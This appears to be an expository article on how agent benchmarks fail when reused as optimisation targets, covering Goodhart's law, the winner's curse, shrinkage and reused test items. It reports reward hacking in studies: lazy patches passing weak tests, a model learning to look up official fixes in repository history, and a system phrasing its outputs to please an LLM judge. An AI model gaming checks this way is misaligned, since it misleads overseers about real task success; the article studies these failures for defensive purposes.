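# Why evaluation metrics fail when reused as optimisation targets for agents

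## From measuring an agent to optimising it

An evaluation metric for an AI agent is a number that summarises how well the agent does some kind of work. The agent is usually a language model that can run commands, edit files or browse the web over many steps, and the metric is often the share of a fixed set of tasks that it completes. Developers use metrics to report what a system can do. They also use them as optimisation targets, by keeping whichever version of the agent scores highest or by training a model until its score goes up. A metric that was accurate enough for the report can fail as a target, largely for a statistical reason. Every practical score contains errors, and a procedure that favours high scores favours the errors that raise them as well as real ability. The general problem is called Goodhart's law. In machine learning, raising the score without advancing the real goal,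 or while setting it back, is called reward hacking.

### One task, three uses

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a coding task from a small Python library that classifies import statements. The agent is asked to add a property that is true for imports that start with a dot and false for all others, and its edit is judged by a set of tests. A correct solution checks whether the module name begins with a dot. A lazier one checks for a dot anywhere in the name, so it wrongly returns true for `import foo.bar`, a case where the request explicitly asks for false. Liu and colleagues had a language model write the lazy version, and it passed all 60 tests because none of them has a dot in the middle of a module name.

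Suppose an agent attempts this task 100 times and produces 60 correct patches (proposed code changes), 10 lazy ones that also pass, and 30 that fail. It scores 70%, ten points above its true success rate of 60%. This error does limited damage if the score is only used to measure the agent, because the agent does not change. It will keep making the lazy edit about one time in ten, so anyone who reads a sample of the passing patches can estimate the excess and subtract it.

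Now a developer wants to choose between this agent and another one, which produces 65 correct patches and one lazy one. The scores are 70 and 66, so the developer picks the worse agent. The lazy patches, which previously only made the score less accurate, now change which agent is chosen. The more agents the developer compares, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest partly because of such errors, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

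During training, the lazy patch earns the same reward as the correct one, so both become more common, and the lazy one may be easier to find. The error then grows during the run. Liu and colleagues measured this growth with a different flaw. Their training containers held the full history of each code repository, including the official fix, and a single command could reveal it. In one run with a nine-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts that tried to access this history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. When they evaluated a fixed model with access to the history and the network, it solved 65% of 60 trials, compared with 50% when both were blocked. A model that has already learned to look up the answer needs retraining, because sealing the container repairs only the evaluation.

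### What the grader gets wrong

The *true objective* is what the designer wants from the agent: in the example, a property that behaves as requested for every import. Someone usually has to read the code to check that, so designers observe the true objective only at a cost or in part. The *proxy* is the score that stands in for it. The *grader* is whatever produces the score, which may be a test suite, an answer checker, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model that has learned to predict human ratings. The *policy* is the rule that turns a situation into the agent's actions, here usually the language model itself. For any one piece of behaviour,

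proxy score = true value + measurement error.

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the lazy patch has a true value of 0 and a score of 1, so its error is +1, a false positive. A false negative has an error of −1. Liu and colleagues give an example from WALinuxAgent, a tool for Azure virtual machines whose help text omitted an option. A patch that adds the option to the printed text fixes the complaint but scores 0, because the deciding test passes only if the function returns the text instead of printing it.

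The false positive rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of *correct* outputs that it rejects. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The agent with 60 correct and 10 lazy patches produced 40 wrong ones, so its false positive rate is 10 in 40, or 25%, while 10 of its 70 passing patches, or 14%, are wrong. Published audits often report the share of passing patches that are wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) does so for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software issues. An auditor wrote new tests for each passing patch and counted only those that the official fix passed and the agent's patch failed. This overturned 26.8% of the passing patches. The figure may be somewhat high, since a patch can differ from the official fix where the issue doesn't specify the behaviour.

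Training tasks have the same problem. Liu and colleagues took 17,861 tasks whose tests distinguished the broken code from the official fix, and had a language model write further patches and run them. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward. On another 3,143 (17.6%), the tests rejected a correct patch that differed from the official one. These task counts don't measure how often an agent would write the bad patch. One cause is that the programmer who writes the tests usually already has the fix. They write the tests to stop the old bug from coming back, and have no reason to anticipate other people's wrong answers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) divides the resulting holes into coverage gaps, where no test exercises the changed code, and semantic blind spots, where a test exercises it but checks too little. One extreme blind spot in Liu and colleagues' collection is a test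 that inverts a black-and-white image and discards the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes.

For optimisation, the most important distinction is between random and exploitable error. Among solutions of equal true quality, *random error* does not depend on what the agent does. If a test fails one run in twenty for every correct patch, no policy can learn to avoid the failure, and repeated runs average it out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up coding benchmark, drops 16 tasks in which an unrelated or flaky failure in a test file could make a correct patch fail. *Exploitable error* is a mistake in the agent's favour that the agent can reproduce often enough for optimisation to reinforce it. The dot check is an example. The help-text case is neither kind of error, because the test rejects one style of correct solution every time, which steers training away from that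 style without creating any false success.

The harm an error does therefore depends on more than its size. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a grader which adds the same constant to every output still ranks them correctly, so it is useless for reporting an absolute level but good for choosing the best output. A grader with a tiny average error can be good for reporting the level but bad for choosing the best output, if the error is concentrated in one behaviour that the agent can repeat.

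### Three ways to select for high scores

*Best-of-n* sampling draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policy does not change, so it could have produced the selected output in a single draw, but rare outputs are more likely to appear with more draws. If a policy produces some exploit in 1% of its outputs, the chance of drawing it at least once is about 15% with 16 draws and about 63% with 100.

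*Prompt or scaffold search* also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer varies the text and software around the model (instructions, examples, memory, tools, rules for retrying), scores each variant and keeps the best. Any shortcut in the winning prompt then affects every later input. Wahi reports a production case in which a language-model judge graded the reasons that a system gave for its findings. One prompt change raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system had adopted wording that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

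*Reinforcement learning* changes the model's weights. The model attempts each task several times, the grader scores the attempts, and an update makes the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely. After hundreds of updates, behaviour that the original model almost never showed can become common.

*Optimisation pressure* commonly means how hard any of these methods pushes towards high scores. One can measure it by the number of candidates, the number of training steps, or how far the policy has moved from where it started. More pressure gives more opportunity to find the grader's errors, but Wahi warns against treating the distance moved as a measure of harm. A policy can reach an exploit after a small change, or change a lot and end up where the grader is accurate.

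The evidence is mixed on how much loose tests hurt a training run. Liu and colleagues trained the same model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with stricter ones. After 200 steps the strict run solved 59.1% of separate benchmark problems, while the loose run never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. Yet the loose run looked better on its own training tasks, having apparently mastered 40.9% of them by step 250, against 29.0% for the strict run. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), however, cites a preregistered comparison on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which leaky tests changed the held-out result by only 0.20 points. Short exercises may offer fewer shortcuts than whole repositories, though neither experiment tests that.

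### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant split the idea into four mechanisms.

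The *regressional* mechanism requires only noise in the metric. If the metric equals the goal plus a random term, selecting for a high metric also selects for a high random term, so the goal will tend to fall short of the score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. Tall people do tend to play better, but anyone who expects the trend to hold as strongly for the chosen team will be disappointed.

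In the *extremal* mechanism, selection reaches a region where the metric no longer relates to the goal as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit, so measured speed stops predicting damage as it usually does.

The *causal* mechanism occurs when someone changes the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, umbrellas are correlated with rain, but carrying one does not make it rain.

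In the *adversarial* mechanism, another party with its own aims causes the metric to fail. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

Measurement error in the everyday sense, where an instrument reads wrongly, enters this scheme as the noise in the regressional mechanism and as the faulty gauge among the extremal cases. Other extremal failures come from a real change in the relation between metric and goal. Causal failures can occur without any misreading, since the umbrella count can be exact. Adversarial failures work through one of the other three mechanisms. If measurement error means score minus true value, all four mechanisms can produce it, and the practical difference is whether anyone could have found the gap before optimisation began. Someone could have found the missing dot test in advance. The open repository history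 is harder to classify, because the copied fix is correct code and should pass the tests, but passing is no longer evidence that the model can repair bugs.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimisation increases, the mechanisms tend to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A developer who has corrected for noise has dealt only with the regressional mechanism, which is the mildest.

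### Why the same grader serves both purposes

Reusing an agent evaluation for training takes almost no effort. NovaSky, which makes a training library, describes a task in Harbor, a popular evaluation framework, as a folder containing a written instruction, a definition of the container the agent works in, and a test script that writes the reward. The same folder works for both evaluation, where the reward is reported, and training, where it is used to update the model's weights.

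Harbor is a framework that grew out of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks released in May 2025. Harbor's *Motivation* says its makers were surprised when people used the benchmark to optimise prompts and run reinforcement learning. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) write that agent developers kept asking how to improve agents as well as evaluate them, and that Harbor does both. Thinking Machines documents a single interface that loads Harbor tasks for training or evaluation, and Prime Intellect runs a public hub of environments for both.

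Commercial demand for agent environments leans heavily towards training. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI published interviews by Barber and Denain with 18 people from frontier labs, younger labs and the start-ups that sell training environments to them. Barber and Denain found that the same environment and task can be used for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or for producing worked examples that a model then imitates. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for reinforcement learning were perhaps 10 to 20 times those for benchmarks. This is one seller's impression of its own customers, so it is better evidence of which use is in greater demand than of the ratio across the industry.

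The interviewees consistently ranked robustness to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". They also wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, because a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score. But an unsound grader is worse than an uninformative one because it rewards the wrong behaviour. It also wastes money, since most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task during training.

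The interviewees said that making environments suitable for optimisation takes many rounds of repair, and later experience supports this. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a reinforcement learning run, describes an audit of the environments before launch and 305 further fixes across 114 environment repositories during training. Some of those environments leaked answers, while others were just broken.

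Anyone about to turn a metric into a target needs answers to these questions:

1. By how much does the winning score overstate the winner, given the noise and the number of candidates?
2. How often have people already made choices on these same test items, and which items has no choice touched?
3. Can further optimisation make the true outcome worse, and under what conditions?
4. How many false positives and false negatives can the intended use tolerate?
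5. What are this grader's actual error rates, on outputs that someone has checked independently?
6. Which exploits are too rare to show up in a random sample but common enough for an optimiser to find?
7. What will reveal, during the run, that the score and the true objective have come apart, and what can the developer do then?

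## Computing how much a selected score overstates

When the highest-scoring of several agents is selected, its score overstates its true performance on average, even if the grader has no exploitable flaws and each agent's score is unbiased. This effect is called the winner's curse. Its size depends on how many agents competed, how much they truly differ and how noisy the scores are, and can be computed with a short formula under simple assumptions.

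### Why the largest estimate is too large

Smith and Winkler studied the effect in business decisions and named it in the title of their 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero over many repetitions, the estimate for the recommended option is biased upwards, because an option is more likely to come top when its error is positive. In 1984 Harrison and March had used the term "postdecision surprise" for a decision's actual value minus its estimated value. Smith and Winkler showed that anyone who consistently picks the highest estimate should expect this difference to be negative.

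Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the error (estimate minus true value) of the option with the highest estimate averages zero or more. Call this option the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher. The winner's error is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero because the estimates had no influence on which option is truly best.

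In Smith and Winkler's examples, if three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With two options the figure is 0.56, with four it is 1.03 and with ten it is 1.54. The overstatement is largest when the options are equally good, because only noise then determines which one is selected. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the overstatement falls to 0.54. If they are −2, 0 and 2, it is still 0.21, even though the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced the low figures to a simulation error. As the true values spread apart, the overstatement therefore shrinks more slowly than readers of the original would think.

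The curse inflates the estimate for the chosen option, but the choice itself may still be good. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had published on the same problem in 2007, makes this point about decision trees, in which an analyst chooses between two options at many separate branches and then averages the results. Prompt selection can have the same structure. Suppose a developer has two prompts and, for each of 20 task categories, keeps the one that scores higher on 50 items. If the prompts are equally good, both succeed about half the time and their errors are independent, the winning score in each category is about 4 points too high on average. The overall score is also about 4 points too high, because averaging over categories reduces random variation but doesn't remove a bias that is upward in every category.

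### The normal model

Suppose the true success rates of the competing agents follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², and each measured score adds an independent normal error with variance e². The measured scores then have variance s² + e². The *reliability* of the scores is the share of that variance that comes from real differences:

h² = s² / (s² + e²).

The covariance between an agent's true value and its measured score is s², because the error has nothing to do with the true value. For normal variables, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor, which here is h²:

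expected true value = μ + h² × (measured score − μ).

This applies to an agent at any score, including the winner. What remains is to find how far ahead the winner's measured score will be. Write κ for the expected maximum of K independent standard normal draws. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, who apply the model to systems that propose changes to themselves and keep what scores better, give κ as about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. Then, on average,

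winner's measured lead over the mean = κ × √(s² + e²)

winner's true lead over the mean = h² × measured lead.

The overstatement is the difference, (1 − h²) times the measured lead. Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

Suppose 16 agents have true success rates with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. At that mean, a test of n independent items has a standard error of about 50/√n points, or 5 points for 100 items. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4 + 25), or about 5.4 points. The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner leads the average agent by about 9.5 points. The reliability, which is the share of score variance that comes from true differences between agents, is 4/29, or 0.14. The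 winner's expected true lead is therefore 1.3 points, and its score overstates its true success rate by about 8.2 points.

| Items | Standard error | Reliability h² | Measured lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.14 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.39 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

As the test gets longer, the winner's measured lead over the mean shrinks and its true lead grows. A perfect test would select an agent about 3.5 points above the mean, so 100 items capture a little over a third of the possible gain and 2,500 capture about 90%. Adding agents helps much less than adding items. With 100 agents and 100 items, the winner's measured lead grows to 13.5 points, but its true lead grows to only 1.9.

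Hu and Tang tested the model on Qwen language models that rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each round the language model wrote four new versions, and Hu and Tang scored all of them on 600 items. They then split those items 200 times into a selection set and a remainder, picked the best version on the selection set, and measured how much of its lead survived on the remainder. With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% survived, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the normal formula's estimate of the surviving share was off by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated the share where a few rewrites were extremely bad, probably because such outliers increase the spread of true values without making the good versions easier to tell apart.

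### Agents that take the same test

The example gave the 16 agents independent errors, as if each had taken a different test. Developers normally give every agent the same items, so easy items raise all the scores together and don't affect the comparison between agents. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time, because only one of the two has to be too high. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen one is right on average.

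When agents take the same test, the amount of error that cancels depends on how often they disagree. An item that two agents both solve, or both fail, gives no information about which is better. Suppose two agents with success rates near 50% disagree on 20 of the 100 items. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.20/100), about 4.5 points, compared with 7.1 if they had taken separate tests. That is equivalent to each agent having an independent error of 3.2 points instead of 5. Of the original error variance of 25 squared points, 15 are shared and cancel in the comparison. If all 16 agents overlap to this degree, the winner's lead is 6.6 measured points and 1.9 true points. Compared with separate tests, this exaggerates the lead less and selects a better agent.

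The shared part still affects the absolute score. If a developer reports that the winner solves 57% of tasks, instead of reporting its lead, that score has a further error with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. This error is as likely to be negative as positive on items that nobody has used before, but not after repeated selection on the same items (see the next section).

Comparisons on small tests remain noisy even after this cancellation, because rewriting an instruction changes many of a model's answers, some for the better and some for the worse. In Hu and Tang's runs, the variance of the score difference between a new instruction and the old one was about 0.03 to 0.2 per item. With 16 items, the standard error of the measured gain is therefore about 4 to 11 points.

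### Shrinking the winner's score

The developer can remove the overstatement using the same line that predicts it, by replacing each measured score with μ + h² × (measured score − μ). This correction, called *shrinkage*, pulls each score towards the mean. In the example with 100 items and separate tests, it lowers a winner's score from 59.5% to 51.3%.

Smith and Winkler recommend a general version of this. Before seeing any estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values. The analyst then combines the prior with the estimates by Bayes' rule and ranks the options by the resulting averages. If the prior and the error distribution are right, the curse disappears, because these averages already take into account all the data used to make the choice.

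Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when every agent's score is equally reliable, but it can reverse the ranking otherwise. Suppose one agent solved 60% of 25 items and another solved 57% of 400, and both come from a group whose true scores have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The 60% shrinks to 50.4% and the 57% to 52.7%, so the agent with the lower observed score is the better choice.

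Ben-Haim's objection is that someone has to supply the probability distributions, which in the normal model means supplying three numbers. The error variance e² follows from the number of items and the pattern of disagreements, and the group's average score gives a fair estimate of μ. The true spread s² is harder to estimate. A developer can subtract e² from the observed variance of the scores, but with 16 agents and 100 items each, the observed variance will be about 29 with a standard error of about 11. Subtracting an e² of 25 leaves only 4, and the estimate could easily come out at zero or at 15. With 2,500 items the observed variance is about 5, give or take 1.8, so the estimate is usable, but there is then little overstatement to correct.

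The mean and spread of true effects can be estimated from earlier experiments. Hu and Tang did this with pilot experiments that scored every proposed change on a large set of items, and they estimated reliability from a run's own logs. With 16 selection items, the winners' average measured advantage differed from the held-out figure by 5.0 points before shrinkage and by no more than 0.6 points after it. The reliability estimates varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, so this kind of shrinkage corrects an average over many selections better than it corrects a single winner.

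For a single choice, it is often simpler to rescore the winner on items that were not used to select it. The new score needs no prior and has no selection bias, though with 100 items it still has a standard error of 5 points.

### Noise wastes selection without reversing it

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same straight line for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using the learned model's score as the proxy. They point out that the expected true value always rises with the proxy, because the slope h² is positive whenever true values differ. More noise makes the slope flatter, and if the scores are all noise, the developer is choosing at random and can expect an average agent. So normal, independent error wastes some or nearly all of the selection effort, but it never makes the chosen agent worse on average than a random pick from the same group.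 Errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution can break this rule, as a later section explains.

So far the selected agent has been compared with the group it came from, but a developer often wants to know whether it beats the agent already in use. Suppose 16 proposed changes would lower an agent's success rate by 2 points on average, with the same spread of 2 and standard error of 5 as before, and the existing agent's success rate is known precisely. The best-scoring change will appear to raise the success rate by about 7.5 points but actually lower it by about 0.7. The change is still better than the average proposal, as the model predicts. Hu and Tang found that this situation is common. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace.

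The remedy is to require a larger measured gain before accepting a change. With independent errors, Hu and Tang's formula for the best threshold is −μ × e²/s², where μ is now the average true effect of a proposal. The threshold is 12.5 points in the example and would be half a point with 2,500 items. Accepting any positive gain, the usual practice, is right only if the average true effect is zero.

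Keeping a change only when its measured gain is positive biases the recorded results even if there is only one candidate. A change that lowers true performance by one standard error will show a positive measured gain about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 5 points, a change that lowers true performance by 5 points would, when kept, be recorded as an average gain of about 2.6 points.

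### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

Reinforcement learning has no count of candidates like the K in the normal model, so researchers often express its optimisation pressure as the distance between the new policy and the old one. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt, take an output y that the new policy produces, and compute the logarithm of how many times more probable y is under the new policy than under the old one. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the new policy's outputs:

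KL(new ‖ old) = average of log [new(y) / old(y)], with y drawn from the new policy.

It is zero if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.

Best-of-n sampling has a simple formula. Rank all possible outputs by score and let u be the fraction of the original policy's outputs that score no higher than a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is also how many times more probable that output has become. The average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) under this density is log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n), so

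KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10 for the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues used in their largest experiment. It grows slowly because each doubling of n adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats.

The derivation assumes that there are so many possible outputs, each so improbable, that u is effectively continuous. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound, although earlier papers had used it as an equality. In one of their examples, a policy has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The best-of-n policy can at most produce the good output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to exact when n² times the probability of the most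 likely output is much smaller than 1.

A similar limit applies to agents graded by pass/fail tests, even if they can write an unlimited number of different patches. If the developer picks at random among the passing patches, the selected policy's divergence from the original is at most log(1/p), where p is the original pass rate. This is the divergence of the original policy restricted to passing patches. For a task the agent passes half the time, the limit is again 0.69 nats, well below the 1.84 that the formula gives for 16 attempts.

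If the original policy's scores are normally distributed, a policy within a given KL divergence of it can raise the average score by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, which gives a limit of 1.92 standard deviations, and its actual gain is close to that, at 1.77. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods. A policy can change in ways that don't affect the score, which increases the KL without adding optimisation pressure.

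### Errors that fresh data do not remove

The calculations so far assume that each score is an unbiased estimate before selection. Under that assumption, scoring the winner again on a held-out set removes the overstatement, because the new errors are independent of the ones that helped it win. If the grader makes the same mistake on the held-out items, rescoring cannot correct for it.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study this problem outside AI agents. A company or public agency has records of which people received which treatment and what happened to them. It fits a model that predicts each person's outcome under each possible treatment, and uses the model to choose a treatment for everyone. It then needs to know how much better the new choices are, but the records contain no outcomes for treatments that people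 did not receive. In *model-based evaluation*, the analyst fills in the missing outcomes with the predictions of a fitted model, often the same one. The reported benefit is then

true benefit + average prediction error on the chosen treatments.

The prediction errors may average to zero over the historical records, but selecting treatments with high predictions favours those whose predictions are too high.

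Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science* for studies that estimate a model, use it to optimise a decision and report the improvement. Of the 55 they found, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those used the same fitted model to choose decisions and to evaluate them. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. Four papers trained a separate evaluation model on separate data.

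These defences can all fail. In Bastani and colleagues' main example, the treatment is a dose between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a maximum at a dose close to 1, then drops steeply to zero at 1. The analyst has unlimited data with randomly assigned doses and fits a straight line through the origin. This model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth. If the outcome peaks at a dose of 0.99 with a value of 100, the line is typically wrong by about 6 points, and nearly all of the error comes from the last hundredth of the range. The fitted line keeps rising there, so the optimiser picks a dose of 1, where the predicted outcome is 99.5 and the true outcome is zero. Splitting the data does not help, since a second unlimited sample gives the same line.

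Bastani and colleagues show that the problem can persist even with a model flexible enough to contain the truth, if the analyst regularises it, which means penalising large coefficients to keep the estimates stable. They imagine two cities where people's job prospects depend on a personal characteristic and not on the city. Nearly everyone in the records went to city B. The data can't show whether the characteristic matters everywhere or only in B, so the penalty splits its effect between the two explanations. The fitted model then wrongly predicts that people with poor prospects would do better in city A. Separate samples reproduce the same split, and so the same false benefit. If the share of people in city A stays fixed, the bias fades as the data grow, but a rarely used option may need a very large sample.

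They also simulated refugee resettlement in the United States, where agencies assign arriving refugees to locations and record whether they find work within 90 days. Published studies had reported that algorithmic matching could raise employment by 22% to 75%. In the simulation, each refugee's chance of a job was the average of a personal effect and a location effect, so once every location was full, no reassignment could change expected total employment. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and matched 1,000 others to 43 locations. With the type of model used in a well-known 2018 study, model-based evaluation showed spurious gains of around 60%.

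The simulation shows that the method can report a benefit where none exists, but Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the real benefits were imaginary. Before publishing their critique, they sent it to the team behind the 2018 study, which then re-evaluated its matches on real records. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs no predictions. It includes only refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. On the original data, where 33.7% of refugees had found work, the model-based estimate of the gain was 13.2 percentage points and the prediction-free estimate was 14.2 (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 28.8). On newer data, the model-based estimate was 8.4 points and the prediction-free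 estimate was 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7).

Bansak and colleagues conclude that their results show no evidence of a winner's curse. They suggest that their models, which pull predictions towards the average, may have understated the differences between locations and so offset any such effect. That is plausible, and most of their other estimates, some of which combine the records with predictions, also show gains of roughly the original size. But the intervals are so wide that an overstatement of several points could go undetected. Bastani and colleagues expect this to be normal for medium-sized datasets, which are large enough to train a model that passes the usual checks but too small to give a precise estimate without a model.

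A reward model or a language-model judge plays the same role for an AI agent as the outcome model does here, since it supplies a score where nobody has observed the true result. Bastani and colleagues did not test such graders, but their argument applies to any grader that is accurate on typical outputs and wrong in some region that selection can reach. For example, if a gap in a test suite lets an agent gain ten points from patches like the lazy import check, and new tasks have the same kind of gap, the agent will gain about ten points on those too. Running more tasks would only estimate the inflated score more precisely.

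## Choosing repeatedly on the same test items

Automatic methods for improving an agent usually choose between versions repeatedly, scoring every version on the same test items. Each choice favours versions that happen to suit those items, so the final score can be far higher than the agent's success rate on new ones. The size of this gap depends heavily on how many items the method used, and a developer can measure it by testing the final agent on other items set aside before the first choice.

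### The keep-if-better loop

The loop works on an *incumbent*, which is the current version of a prompt or scaffold, and repeats these steps:

1. A language model reads the incumbent, usually with some examples of its failures, and writes several changed versions.
2. Each new version runs on a fixed selection set and receives a score.
3. If the best new version scores higher than the incumbent, it becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
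4. The next round begins, with the same selection set.

Researchers call this acceptance rule *greedy*, because any measured gain is enough.

Suppose the incumbent truly solves 50% of tasks but scored 60% on the selection set by luck. It keeps the extra ten points in every later round because the items never change. A new version that truly solves 55% of tasks and scores 55% is therefore rejected. The incumbent's inflated score prevents many harmful changes from being accepted, but also some real improvements. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*.

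The incumbent's score never falls in a greedy loop, so the log can only show progress, even if no version is better than the first. By the last round, the incumbent has the highest score of any version tried. Suppose a loop runs for 20 rounds with four candidates each, every candidate is as good as the starting version, and any two versions disagree on 20% of items. By the normal formula from the previous section, the highest of the 81 scores will on average be about 19 points above the starting score if the selection set has 16 items, and about 5 points above if it has 256.

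### Reported and real gains

Hu and Tang ran such loops with the self-rewriting Qwen models from the previous section on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). They set out five hypotheses in a written plan before the main runs, which used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and began with a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each round the model received four examples of its failures and then produced four rewrites. Hu and Tang took these examples from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring, and measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items.

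The table gives averages over eight greedy runs per cell, in percentage points. "Excess" is the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
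| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. As hypothesised, the larger set clearly reduced the excess in three settings, but the reduction on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

The other hypotheses had less support. Larger selection sets produced better instructions on TREC but not detectably on GSM8K. In exploratory runs on Banking77, loops with 16 items had lowered the model's accuracy by 5.4 points, and Hu and Tang expected another loss in the main runs. There, accuracy changed by an average of −0.6 points and fell in only half the runs, while the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses, about stricter acceptance rules, also failed.

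The excess grew over the run. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points above the starting instruction's own excess in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that. The normal model describes only the first round, before any earlier choice has used the items. For changes accepted in that round, it implied an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and Hu and Tang observed 9.1. For changes that replaced an earlier winner, it implied 9.7 points, but they observed only 5.2. Lock-in would produce this gap, because the new incumbent's luck replaces the old incumbent's luck instead of adding to it. It is unclear how many real improvements lock-in blocked. About 14% of late candidates seemed better than their incumbent, but by less than 1.8 points, which is too small a difference to distinguish from zero with 600 items.

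A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, and most rewrites after the first made things worse. Developers more often start from a prompt that already works. To imitate this, Hu and Tang used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and started from an instruction that an earlier loop had produced. With 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first half, so the significance tests on the combined runs are exploratory, but the overstatement with 16 items was large in both halves.

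### GEPA and MIPROv2

The same problem appears in two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA has a language model analyse failures and rewrite the instruction. It keeps a pool of promising versions and returns the one that scores best on a validation set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions first, then searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and scored the returned programs on the held-out items.

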